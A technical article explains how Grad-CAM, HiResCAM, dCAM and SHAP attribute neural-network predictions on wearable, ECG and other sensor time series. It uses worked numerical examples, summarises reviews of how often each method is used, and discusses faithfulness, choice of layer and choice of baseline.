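# Grad-CAM and SHAP as explanations of neural networks on time-series sensor data

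## Sensor windows, neural networks and explanations after training

Grad-CAM and SHAP, both introduced in 2017, are methods for explaining why a trained neural network gave a certain output for a certain input. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) for networks that classify images, and Lundberg and Lee designed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) for predictive models in general. Researchers now apply both to time-series sensor data, such as the signals from a wristband, an electrocardiograph or an engine. Both methods produce attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input mattered to the output. Grad-CAM derives its scores from activations inside the network and shows where in time the network responded. SHAP compares the output with a reference output and divides the difference among the inputs. The two methods can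 give quite different explanations of the same prediction, and a person looking at a sensor signal often has no independent way to tell which is right.

### A window and its channels

A typical source of such data is a wrist device with an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, and a gyroscope, which measures rotation about three axes. Each axis supplies one signal, or channel, so the device has six channels. At 50 readings a second, 2.56 seconds of recording give 128 readings per channel. This 128-by-6 block of 768 numbers is a window, and the network receives it as one input. In general, a window $X$ has $T$ time steps and $C$ channels, and $X_{t,c}$ is the reading of channel $c$ at step $t$. For each window, the network computes one score per class (such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs), and a final softmax operation turns the scores into probabilities that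 add up to 1.

Window length and the number of channels vary between studies. Navakauskas and Dumpis (2025), in *Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, used smartphone recordings from the same two kinds of sensor at 100 readings a second, and gave their networks windows ranging from one time step to 100, or one second. A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) has 12 channels, called leads. The length of the window also limits what any explanation can refer to. Someone who walks at two steps a second takes about five steps in a 2.56-second window, so the window contains the rhythm of the walk but not a gradual slowing over a minute.

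### How networks process a window

Most of the networks in this field are convolutional. A convolution slides a filter, a short row of weights learned during training, along the signal. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the readings beneath them and adds up the products. *Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a filter with three weights of 1/3, which computes a moving average of a single channel. On the readings 0, 3 and 9, that filter gives 4. A filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 responds to a rising signal, and gives 9 on the same readings.

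When the window has several channels, a one-dimensional convolution still slides only along time, but the filter spans every channel at once. A filter five steps long on the wrist device has 5 × 6 = 30 weights. Its output at step $t$ is

$$A_k(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k + \sum_{c=1}^{6}\sum_{j=-2}^{2} w_k(j,c)\, X_{t+j,\,c}\Big)$$

where $k$ is the number of the filter, $b_k$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The series $A_k$ is a feature map, and a layer with 64 filters produces 64 of them.

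Because the filter sums over $c$, the feature map keeps the time of an event but loses the channel. Suppose a filter has weights of 1 on one accelerometer axis and one gyroscope axis, and zeros elsewhere. Its activation is 2 whether the accelerometer reads 2 and the gyroscope 0, or the reverse. *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with recordings of two badminton strokes, the smash and the clear. Class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, marked one stretch of time across all the channels, so it was unclear what aspect of the movement distinguished the two strokes.

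Networks stack such layers, often with pooling between them. Pooling replaces a group of neighbouring activations with their maximum or average, which shortens the feature maps and widens the receptive field, the stretch of the original window that can affect a single activation. In a network with three convolutional layers, filters of length five, and pooling by two after the first and second layers, an activation in the first layer depends on 5 readings, one in the second on 14, and one in the third on 32. At 50 readings a second, those 32 readings last 0.64 seconds, a quarter of the window, and the final feature map has 32 positions instead of 128. A heat map from that layer cannot place an event more finely than those positions allow, even if it looks smooth after a program stretches it back to full length. The ECG network in *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026)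 goes further. It has 22 one-dimensional convolutional layers with filters of length seven, and its time resolution halves every two layers. At 500 readings a second, six layers increase the spacing between neighbouring activations from 2 to 16 milliseconds.

Many of these networks end with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean. The class score is then a weighted sum of the means, so a pattern contributes equally to the score wherever it occurs in the window.

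Other designs keep the channels separate. In a two-dimensional convolutional network, the engineer can treat the window as a 128-by-6 image and use filters that cover several time steps but only one channel. Each feature map then has a row for every channel, so a heat map drawn from it can separate the accelerometer from the gyroscope. However, no filter combines channels. If the network must recognize a gesture by a jolt that coincides with a twist of the wrist, it can detect the jolt and the twist, but averaging over time removes the information that they happened together. Boniol and colleagues tested a two-part design that applies per-channel filters first and then merges the channels in a later layer. They found that it was about as accurate as the per-channel network and also missed features that depend on several channels.

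Recurrent networks process the window one time step at a time and carry forward a state, a set of numbers that summarises the earlier steps. The common types are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Navakauskas and Dumpis chose them partly because they keep every time step, whereas pooling in a convolutional network blurs individual moments. Recurrent layers have no convolutional feature maps, so Grad-CAM applies only if the network also contains convolutional layers. Such hybrids are common in activity recognition, but Grad-CAM explains only their convolutional part, not the recurrent states. Graph networks represent sensors or body joints as nodes and combine each node's values with those of the nodes linked to it. Their feature maps can extend over joints as well as time. SHAP in its general form needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works with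 all of these designs.

Grad-CAM also needs gradients. A gradient is the rate at which one number in the network changes when another changes by a tiny amount. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights to adjust each weight slightly and lower the error. Gradient-based explanation methods hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of a class score with respect to a reading or an activation. If the score is $3a - 2b$, the gradient is 3 for $a$ and −2 for $b$. Gradients describe small changes around the current input and can miss the effect of large ones. For example, if the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$ and $a$ is 0.5, the gradient is zero, although raising $a$ to 3 would raise the score to 2.

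### Explaining one prediction, or a whole model

Both methods are post hoc, meaning that they analyse a trained network without changing it. Designers can instead build an intrinsic explanation into the model, for instance by making it recognise simple sub-activities before it identifies a complex one. Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, consider intrinsic methods more faithful but harder to transfer between datasets, and report that post-hoc methods dominate because they work with existing accurate networks.

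An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Grad-CAM maps and SHAP values are local, but researchers often average absolute SHAP values over many windows to rank the channels overall. They use absolute values because a channel that pushes half the predictions up and the other half down could otherwise average to zero. Someone who wants to know why a fall detector went off on a particular occasion needs a local explanation. Benos and colleagues, in a study that Kundu and colleagues review, used SHAP globally to find which body-worn sensors mattered most for recognising farm work alongside robots, which is relevant to where the sensors should be placed.

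An explanation of any kind can be plausible without being faithful, and this error is hard to notice. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how right it looks to a person. Suppose that everyone who supplied the walking data wore the strap loosely, so that the device sat at a tilt and gravity added a constant offset to one accelerometer axis. A network could then separate walking from standing by the offset alone. A heat map that marked each footfall would look right to an expert but misdescribe the network. The correct map would show a flat band along that axis, which would look meaningless. In a similar real case, Bragança and colleagues, whose work Navakauskas and Dumpis summarise, found that SHAP rankings changed significantly with how researchers split the data between training and testing. The difference exposed models that had fitted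 the habits of individual users.

Arends and colleagues adopt a more detailed definition from Markus and colleagues, who use the term fidelity. Fidelity consists of completeness, meaning the explanation contains enough information to compute the output, and soundness, meaning it accurately reflects the model's decision process. Arends and colleagues object to the common practice of showing a few heat maps that "look right" and treating them as trustworthy. Tests of faithfulness replace this visual judgement with measurement, for example by altering the readings that an attribution ranks highest and recording how much the output changes.

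### Why sensor data are harder than images

A person can judge whether a heat map on a photograph is plausible. If a network labels a picture "dog" and the map covers the grass instead of the dog, the viewer has found a problem. A person cannot check a highlighted half-second of gyroscope signal this way. Kundu and colleagues describe activity data as noisy, strongly correlated and only indirectly related to the labels, and point out that people cannot inspect the raw input as they can an image or a text. Even cardiologists, who are trained to read signals, get limited help from these explanations. In *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia*, Oporto, Mauricio and colleagues (2026) report that highlighted regions of an ECG do not always match the features a clinician would use for the diagnosis.

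Correlation is a deeper problem because it makes the question of which reading mattered partly ill-posed. At 50 readings a second, neighbouring readings are 20 milliseconds apart, and a wrist moves little in that time, so if one reading is removed, its neighbours still supply nearly the same information. Channels overlap too, sometimes exactly. Three of the 12 leads of an ECG can be calculated from other leads, so a network could make the same predictions using either a lead or the ones that determine it. An attribution method has to divide the credit between them, and different rules for doing so can be defensible. The problem has been reported for LIME, a relative of SHAP that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one input. Two studies reviewed by Kundu and colleagues, one on brain signals and one on motion sensors, found that LIME's explanations became unstable or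 varied between instances when the inputs were correlated.

Some evidence lies in the relation between moments, not at a single point in the signal. In an arrhythmia, for example, each beat may look normal while the intervals between beats are irregular. A heat map can highlight the beats, the gaps or everything, but it cannot show that the irregular timing is the reason for the prediction. The same holds for the cadence that separates walking from running. *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring* (2026) lists such temporal dependencies among the reasons that sensor data is difficult to explain, and proposes explanations based on components that a specialist would recognise instead of raw readings. A specialist can judge such an explanation, though someone must first decide which components to include.

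### How widely researchers use the two methods

Recent reviews show that studies of wearable and movement data use SHAP much more often than Grad-CAM. Abdelaal, Aupetit and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics*, examined 25 health studies from 2018 to 2022. Twenty-two used post-hoc methods, 12 used SHAP, and one used class activation mapping. *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis* (2025) reviews 31 studies of how people walk. Eleven used SHAP and three used Grad-CAM, including one that used both. The gap is narrower across healthcare more broadly. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2026) reviews 36 studies, many of them on medical images. About 21 used SHAP and about 12 used Grad-CAM.

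These totals overstate how often researchers have applied SHAP to raw windows. Of the 11 SHAP studies in the gait review, six gave their models only tables of computed quantities, such as stride duration, and only three included a convolutional or recurrent network among their models. Explaining a dozen named quantities is much easier than explaining 768 readings. *HealthCAT* (2026), a paper on wearable data, reports that DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, requires a lot of computation on long sequences and that its scores typically describe whole features without locating them in time.

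Many researchers who train networks on raw signals offer no explanation. Oporto and colleagues reviewed 121 studies that classify ECGs with deep networks, most of them convolutional. They found 23 explanation techniques, including Grad-CAM, but give conflicting figures, 59 and 43, for the number of studies that used any.

Studies rarely check the explanations they produce. Only one of the 31 gait studies reported the fidelity of its local explanations, and only five of the 25 wearable studies tested theirs with potential users. Some researchers now apply both Grad-CAM and SHAP to the same network for different purposes. *Explainable Temporal Deep Learning for EEG‐Based Depression Detection Using Resting‐State Brain Dynamics*, a 2026 study of brain recordings, uses Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer to identify the informative periods and SHAP to rank the electrode channels. It presents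 the results as descriptions of the model, not as evidence about the causes of depression.

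## How Grad-CAM builds a heat map over time

Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of one convolutional layer into a single curve over time. Each feature map records when its filter responded, and the method uses gradients to work out how much each filter mattered to the class being explained. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) sets out the procedure for images. The steps are the same for a one-dimensional network, with time in place of height and width.

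### The calculation step by step

Grad-CAM first runs the window through the network in an ordinary forward pass and stores the feature maps $A_1, \dots, A_K$ of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one. Each map has $T'$ positions, fewer than the window's $T$ time steps if the network pools. The forward pass also yields $s_c$, the score for class $c$ before the softmax.

The program then computes the gradient of $s_c$ with respect to every stored activation, written $\partial s_c / \partial A_k(t)$. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over time to get one weight per feature map:

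$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{T'} \sum_{t=1}^{T'} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(t)}$$

It adds up the feature maps with these weights and replaces negative values with zero:

$$L^c(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k^c A_k(t)\Big)$$

Finally, the program interpolates the result from $T'$ positions to $T$ time steps and usually divides it by its maximum so that the values run from 0 to 1.

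Suppose the layer has two feature maps with four positions each, $A_1 = (4, 2, 0, 0)$ and $A_2 = (0, 2, 6, 0)$. The network takes the mean of each map, 1.5 and 2, and computes the score for walking as 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 2 = 1. Raising any one activation in $A_1$ by 1 raises the map's mean by 0.25 and the score by 0.5, while the same change in $A_2$ lowers the score by 0.25. Grad-CAM therefore weights the maps by 0.5 and −0.25, and the weighted sum is (2, 0.5, −1.5, 0). It then sets the negative value to zero, which gives (2, 0.5, 0, 0), and divides by the largest value to get (1, 0.25, 0, 0). The heat map is strongest in the first quarter of the window.

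Removing negative values also hides the third quarter, which lowered the score by 1.5. Selvaraju and colleagues removed them because negative values in a photograph probably belong to objects of other classes. Keeping them raised the error rate for locating the labelled object on a standard image benchmark from 59.7% to 75.0%. That test measures how well a map outlines an object, but someone studying a sensor window may well want to see the evidence against a class.

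For this purpose, Selvaraju and colleagues offer a version with negated gradients, which highlights the regions whose removal would make the network more confident. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map becomes (0, 0, 1.5, 0). Every step before the ReLU is linear, so the negated map is exactly the part that the ordinary map discards. In *Choose Your Explanation* (2024), Tempel, Groos and colleagues used both versions on recordings of body movement to separate the joints that raised a class score from those that lowered it. If a program scales each map to its own maximum, the colours of the two maps are not comparable, since the maxima of 2 and 1.5 in the example would both appear as 1.

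### The origin in class activation mapping

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed for networks that end in global average pooling and a single linear layer. If $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects the mean of feature map $k$ to class $c$, the score (apart from a constant) is

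$$s_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{T'} \sum_t A_k(t) = \frac{1}{T'} \sum_t \sum_k w_k^c A_k(t)$$

Swapping the two sums turns the score into a total over time, and the inner sum is the class activation map. In the walking example, the contributions 2, 0.5, −1.5 and 0 add up to the score of 1. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, the map shows exactly how much each time step in that layer contributes to the score.

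Few image networks of the time had this ending, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers of existing networks and retrain them. This lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points in most cases. Grad-CAM makes the change unnecessary. In a network of the CAM type, the gradient of the score with respect to any activation in map $k$ is $w_k^c / T'$, so the average gradient is the same number and Grad-CAM reproduces CAM up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM also produces maps for networks with other endings, because they have gradients too, but those maps no longer account exactly for the score.

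### When averaging the gradients misleads

Some networks flatten their feature maps into one long list and give every position its own output weight, instead of averaging each map. A fall detector could benefit from this, because a jolt followed by stillness suggests a fall, and separate weights can let early activity raise the class score and later activity lower it. Suppose a network has a single feature map (4, 1, 0, 0) with output weights (1, −1, 0, 0). The score is 4 − 1 = 3. The gradients equal the weights, and their average is 0. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by this average, so the heat map is blank even though the score is 3.

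Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified the averaging step as the fault. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and only then adds up the feature maps:

$$H^c(t) = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(t)} \, A_k(t)$$

For the fall detector this gives (4, −1, 0, 0), which adds up to the score of 3.

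Users can at least see that something is wrong when the map is blank, but Grad-CAM can also produce a map that highlights the wrong position. With activations (1, 4, 0, 0) and weights (2, 0, 0, 0), the score is 2 and comes entirely from the first position. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives (0.5, 2, 0, 0), which peaks at the second position even though that position had no effect on the score. HiResCAM gives (2, 0, 0, 0). Averaging the absolute gradients, a variant that Selvaraju and colleagues tried, does not solve the problem. In the fall example, it gives (2, 0.5, 0, 0), which presents the second position as support for a fall when it counted against one.

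The two methods agree whenever the gradient for each feature map is the same at every position. Global average pooling after the last convolutional layer guarantees this at that layer, whatever follows the pooling, because the score then depends only on the mean of each map. The table shows the results for common final layers. Its last column refers to the sum of the heat map before negative values are removed, and excludes the constant in the output layer.

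| What follows the last convolutional layer | Do Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree? | Which map adds up to the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, one linear layer | Yes | Both |
| Global average pooling, several dense layers | Yes | Neither, in general |
| Flattening, one linear layer | Not in general | HiResCAM |
| Global max pooling, one linear layer | Not in general | HiResCAM |
| Flattening, several dense layers | Not in general | Neither, in general |

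Draelos and Carin measured the difference on photographs, using two networks that end in a single fully connected layer. Grad-CAM deviated from the exact contributions for all 20 classes. HiResCAM's deviation was zero because its formula defines the exact contributions for such networks. The experiment therefore measures how much averaging distorts a map, but it does not independently test HiResCAM. The researchers also showed 250 pairs of maps to crowd workers, who judged the less faithful Grad-CAM maps more focused on the named object for 18 of the 20 classes.

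### Recovering the channels

In a one-dimensional network, $L^c(t)$ is indexed by time but not by sensor channel. The first layer adds the channels together, and no weighting of the feature maps can separate them again.

A heat map that doesn't distinguish between channels can still reveal timing faults. In *Explaining One-Dimensional Convolutional Models in Human Activity Recognition and Biometric Identification Tasks*, Aquino, Costa and Costa Filho (2022) applied Grad-CAM to one-dimensional convolutional networks trained on windows of accelerometer data. The maps helped them find discontinuities in the signals of a public dataset, which can bias a network trained on it.

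With two-dimensional filters that cover one channel each, the feature maps have a row per channel and the formulas gain an index:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{T'C} \sum_{t}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(t,j)}, \qquad L^c(t,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(t,j)\Big)$$

where $j$ is the number of the channel. The width of the filters is what keeps the channels apart, and a two-dimensional network with wide filters mixes them as well. If each filter covers three neighbouring channels, an activation after three layers depends on up to seven, more than the wrist device has. Pe, Buonocore and colleagues, in *SignalGrad-CAM*, a 2025 paper on software for signals, report a two-dimensional electrocardiogram network whose map gave all 12 leads equal scores because of the shape of its filters.

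Even with narrow filters, each feature map has a single weight for all its channels. Suppose a filter responds with 4 to a jolt on either the accelerometer or the gyroscope, but later layers use only the accelerometer's response. The gradients are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both channels a score of 2. HiResCAM gives them 4 and 0. A network with a separate convolutional branch for each channel avoids this problem, because each branch has its own feature maps and weights. *Harnessing eXplainable artificial intelligence for feature selection in time series energy forecasting* (van Zyl, Ye and Naidoo, 2024) adapted Grad-CAM to a network with several such branches, or heads. The program must then scale all the branches by a common maximum, because scaling each separately makes the peak of an irrelevant channel look as important as the peak of a decisive one.

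Narrow filters and separate branches miss patterns across channels, so several designs try to capture patterns both within and across channels in one network. In a 2019 demonstration, *Explainable Deep Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, Assaf and Schumann use two stages in series. The first applies filters of one channel each and merges the resulting feature maps into one, which still has a row per channel. The second applies filters that span all the channels. Grad-CAM gives a map over time and channels when applied to the first stage, and a map over time alone when applied to the second. They tested the network on nine weather and plant measurements from a solar power station. It predicted the station's average output with 86% accuracy, against 87% for an ordinary one-dimensional network and 83% for a two-dimensional one. The two-stage design is called MTEX-CNN,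 and the paper *MTEX-CNN* also applies it to rare server outages.

The second stage of MTEX-CNN receives only the first stage's output. Fauvel, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *XCM*, argue that this loses timing information, so they place the two kinds of filter in parallel. In one branch of XCM, each filter covers a single channel, and in the other, each filter spans all channels. Both branches read the raw window. The network joins their outputs, applies another convolution and ends in global average pooling. On 30 public datasets, XCM had an average accuracy rank of 2.3 among 11 classifiers, compared with 7.2 for MTEX-CNN. Pham et al. (2022), in *TSEM*, credit the improvement to the parallel layout. In a control experiment by Fauvel and colleagues, a version of XCM with the same blocks in series ranked 5.0, which supports this explanation. XCM's channel map still uses Grad-CAM's single weight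 per filter, so it can mark a channel as important even if the later layers don't use it.

dCAM, the method of Boniol and colleagues, keeps filters that span all the channels and finds each channel's share by shuffling. The network receives a stack of rows, each containing every channel in a different order, so that each channel occupies every slot once. A filter covers a whole row, and its weights belong to slots, not to particular channels. After training, the program runs the window through the network in 100 random orders and records, for each channel and moment, the average activation when that channel sat in slot 1, slot 2 and so on. If a channel matters, its slot should make a difference. Its score at time $t$ is therefore the variance of those averages across slots, multiplied by the overall activation at $t$.

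Suppose there are six channels, and the activation is 6 when the vertical accelerometer axis is in the first slot and 0 otherwise. The average activations with that axis in each slot are (6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which have a variance of 5. For any other channel, the average is 0 in the first slot and 1.2 in each of the other slots, because the vertical axis then comes first in one out of five orders. These averages have a variance of 0.2, one twenty-fifth of the vertical axis's. The variance does not show whether a channel raised or lowered the activation.

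Boniol and colleagues compared these approaches on synthetic recordings in which they knew where the evidence was. In one kind of recording, patterns inserted into two random channels identified the class. In the other, both classes contained such patterns, and the class depended on whether two of them occurred at the same moment. The score for each map is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the map ranks every inserted reading above all the others. The table gives the results for ten-channel recordings built from the brightness curves of stars. All the networks except MTEX-CNN are versions of ResNet, a common convolutional design.

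| Network and map | Accuracy, separate patterns | Map score | Accuracy, simultaneous patterns | Map score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CAM | 95% | 0.07 | 71% | 0.03 |
| Single-channel filters, CAM | 100% | 0.92 | 53% | 0.03 |
| MTEX-CNN, Grad-CAM | 99% | 0.40 | 58% | 0.15 |
| Shuffled channels, dCAM | 100% | 0.38 | 100% | 0.43 |
| Random map | – | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |

Single-channel filters gave by far the best maps when each pattern was informative by itself, but the network was close to guessing when only the coincidence of patterns mattered. dCAM was the only approach that handled both cases. With 60 channels and simultaneous patterns, however, the shuffled networks classified only 55% to 64% of recordings correctly, and their maps were close to random. dCAM also requires a network trained on the stacked input, so it cannot explain one already trained on ordinary input. The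 stacked input did not reduce accuracy on 23 real datasets, where the shuffled ResNet averaged 79% and the ordinary one 77%.

### Layer choice and resolution

In the wrist-device network with three convolutional layers and two rounds of pooling, the positions of the last feature map are 80 milliseconds apart, but each activation depends on 0.64 seconds of signal. If only one position is active, linear interpolation draws a triangle about 0.16 seconds wide. The interpolation creates the triangle's slopes, and the event that caused the activation could lie anywhere in the 0.64 seconds.

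An earlier layer has closer spacing and a shorter receptive field, but Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, and found that maps of images located objects progressively worse in earlier layers. Grad-CAM averages each filter's gradient over all positions, which helps explain this result. An early filter may respond to any rising edge, and a window contains many. Whether an edge supports the class depends on what surrounds it, so the gradient varies from position to position, and a single weight per filter cannot capture that variation. For the same reason, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can differ at an early layer even if the network ends in global average pooling. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that maps from a 200-layer image network changed little between most neighbouring layers, but changed more where the network reduced the size of its feature maps. The choice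 of layer matters in sensor networks too, and Tempel and colleagues compared maps from different layers of their movement models.

Engineers can also design the network to produce a finer map. Zhou and colleagues removed late layers from GoogLeNet, an image network, so that its final maps had 14 × 14 positions instead of 7 × 7. The error in locating objects fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, while the classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%.

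XCM goes further by avoiding pooling before the layers that Grad-CAM uses. It pads the ends of the window so that the feature maps keep the window's full length and need no stretching in time. Fauvel and colleagues tested the effect on 20 synthetic recordings of 100 time steps and two channels. All were sine waves, and half had a square signal on one channel from step 60 to step 80. XCM and MTEX-CNN both classified the ten test recordings correctly. In the recording illustrated in the paper, XCM's time map was high from step 63 to step 76, an overlap of 0.65 with the true interval, while MTEX-CNN's overlap was 0.40. These overlaps come from one recording and one threshold. A network could also recognise the square signal from only part of it, and a faithful map would then not cover the whole interval.

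A feature map can have a value for every time step and still have a long receptive field. Fauvel and colleagues chose XCM's filter length for accuracy on each dataset, and on 15 of the 30 public datasets the chosen filters were at least 80% as long as the whole recording. In a map from one of these networks, most of the recording can influence the value at each time step.

### Regression, recurrent networks and transformers

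Grad-CAM needs only an output that has a gradient, so it also works for regression, where the network predicts a quantity such as tomorrow's electricity demand. The program uses the gradient of the predicted number instead of a class score, and the map shows what raised the prediction. If a network forecasts a demand of 40 when 100 is typical, the user probably wants to know why the forecast is so low, but the ReLU removes the evidence that lowered it. The negated version restores that evidence, though neither version compares the forecast with a typical one, whereas SHAP does. Assaf and Schumann avoided the problem by dividing the solar station's output into six bands and treating each as a class. There could then be positive evidence for the lowest band, and its map highlighted the hours when little sunlight reached the panels.

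In a hybrid network, convolutional layers usually come first, and a recurrent layer then reads their feature maps one step at a time. Grad-CAM still produces a map because gradients flow back through the recurrent layer. However, an early activation can affect the score only through all the later states, so its gradient may be much smaller than that of a late one. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over time and gives both activations the same weight, so an early event can look important after its influence has faded. The examples of Pe and colleagues fit this account. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave almost identical maps for two purely convolutional activity-recognition networks, but different maps for two hybrids with LSTM layers.

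In graph networks for body movement, Grad-CAM can highlight individual joints as well as moments in time. Tempel and colleagues used a network that processes position, velocity, acceleration and bone data in four branches before merging them. They took gradients after the merge, where the maps no longer separate the four kinds of data.

Grad-CAM can also be applied to a transformer, even though a transformer has no convolutional feature maps. A transformer divides the window into segments and represents each segment by a list of numbers, which every layer updates by a mechanism called attention. Each position in the list, taken across all the segments, can serve as a feature map in the same formulas. However, attention lets every segment draw on all the others, so after one layer a high value at one segment may reflect readings from anywhere in the window. Many transformers also compute the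 class score from one extra segment that stands for the whole window. In these models, the gradients at the last layer's output are zero for all the real segments and the map is blank, so the user has to choose an earlier layer.

### Software for signals

Most Grad-CAM programs are designed for images. SignalGrad-CAM, a Python package by Pe and colleagues, accepts one- and two-dimensional networks built in PyTorch or TensorFlow. It offers both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, processes windows in batches, and can colour the raw signal by importance with an axis in seconds. Running both methods on the same layer takes little computation, and a difference between the maps means that Grad-CAM lost information by averaging the gradients.

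The package's developers, Pe and colleagues, tried it on recordings of 25 body joints with three coordinates each. For a thumbs-up gesture, one two-dimensional network's map marked the fingers of the right hand, but the maps of their two-dimensional networks also marked irrelevant parts such as the left knee or the head. They attribute this to the networks. For the purely convolutional network, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agreed closely, which supports this explanation because it rules out Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients as the cause.

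One feature of the package needs care. Grad-CAM calls for the gradient of the raw score, but many published networks output only probabilities. SignalGrad-CAM then uses the logarithm of the probability $p_c$, and its developers argue that this differs from the score only by a constant, which has no gradient. For a softmax output, the relation is

$$\ln p_c = s_c - \ln \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

and the last term changes with the activations. If walking and climbing stairs are the only classes, an activation that raises both scores equally has a positive gradient for the walking score and none for $\ln p_c$. The map therefore shows what favours walking over stairs, which may be useful but is a different explanation. Nor does the logarithm improve on the probability itself. It divides every gradient by the same number, $p_c$, and scaling the map to a maximum of 1 cancels that out. An engineer with access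 to the raw scores should take the gradients from them.

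## How Shapley values share out a prediction among sensor readings

SHAP replaces some of the readings in a window, records how the network's output changes, and divides the total change among the readings. It divides the change using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game.

### From a game to a model

A cooperative game has a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives the payoff $v(S)$ of every group, or coalition, $S$. The amount that a player adds can depend on who has already joined. Shapley's rule therefore goes through every order in which the players can join, notes how much the payoff changes when player $i$ arrives, and averages those amounts:

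$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. With three players, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other players.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies the rule to a model by treating parts of the input as the players and the output as the payoff. For the wrist device, the players could be the 768 readings, a few segments of time or the six channels. Six channels form only 64 coalitions, but 768 readings form so many that programs have to estimate the values from a sample of them.

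Suppose a model takes two sensor readings and outputs $f = x_1 x_2$. For readings of 2 and 3, the output is 6. If an absent reading counts as 0, the output is 0 with neither reading, 0 with either one alone and 6 with both. The first reading added therefore contributes 0, and the second contributes 6. A reading's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders, so each reading gets 3, and the two values sum to the prediction.

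Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the difference $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Symmetry means that two players that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share. The dummy axiom means that a player that never adds anything receives zero. Linearity means that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

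Lundberg and Lee restate the theorem with three properties: local accuracy (their name for efficiency), missingness (an input that is already missing receives zero) and consistency. Consistency means that a player's share does not fall if the model changes so that the player adds at least as much to every coalition as before. They argue that symmetry follows from these properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that it does not, because a rule that adds the players in one fixed order also has all three properties. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$, with every reading equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, adding the players in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ gives the whole output to $x_3$, while the Shapley values are 1/3 each. The theorem holds once symmetry is added back as an axiom.

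A larger difficulty is that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi list several choices from the literature that give very different attributions for the same model, and each set of attributions could be called the unique Shapley value.

When the readings are continuous, the four axioms allow more than one attribution, even with a fixed baseline. Integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, also satisfies them. For $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, it gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi obtain a unique attribution for a single baseline by adding two axioms. The first requires that changing a reading's units not change the attributions. The second requires that, if the function never decreases as a reading rises, raising that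 reading never lowers its attribution.

### What stands in for an absent reading

A network trained on complete windows cannot process one with gaps, so a program must replace each missing reading with a number. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) notes that zeros and the mean of the data are common choices. Another option is to insert readings from many background windows in turn and average the outputs. The table shows the results of all three methods for the product model at (2, 3), with a background of two inputs, (0, 0) and (2, 2), whose mean is (1, 1).

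| What replaces absent readings | Reference output | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The mean, (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both background inputs, averaged | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The last two rows differ because the output for the average input is 1, while the average output is 2. These two values are equal for every linear model, but they can differ for a neural network because it is not linear.

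What the Shapley values explain depends on this choice. With zeros, they explain why the output differs from the output for a window of zeros. For a gyroscope, such a window represents a device that is not rotating, which is a sensible comparison. For a raw accelerometer, it represents a device in free fall, because a device at rest reads about 9.8 metres per second squared due to gravity. If the program first subtracts each channel's mean, zero represents the mean instead.

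With the mean window as the baseline, Shapley values explain why the model's output differs from its output for an average window. Footfalls occur at different moments in different windows, so averaging many walking windows cancels the rhythm and leaves a nearly flat signal unlike any real recording of walking.

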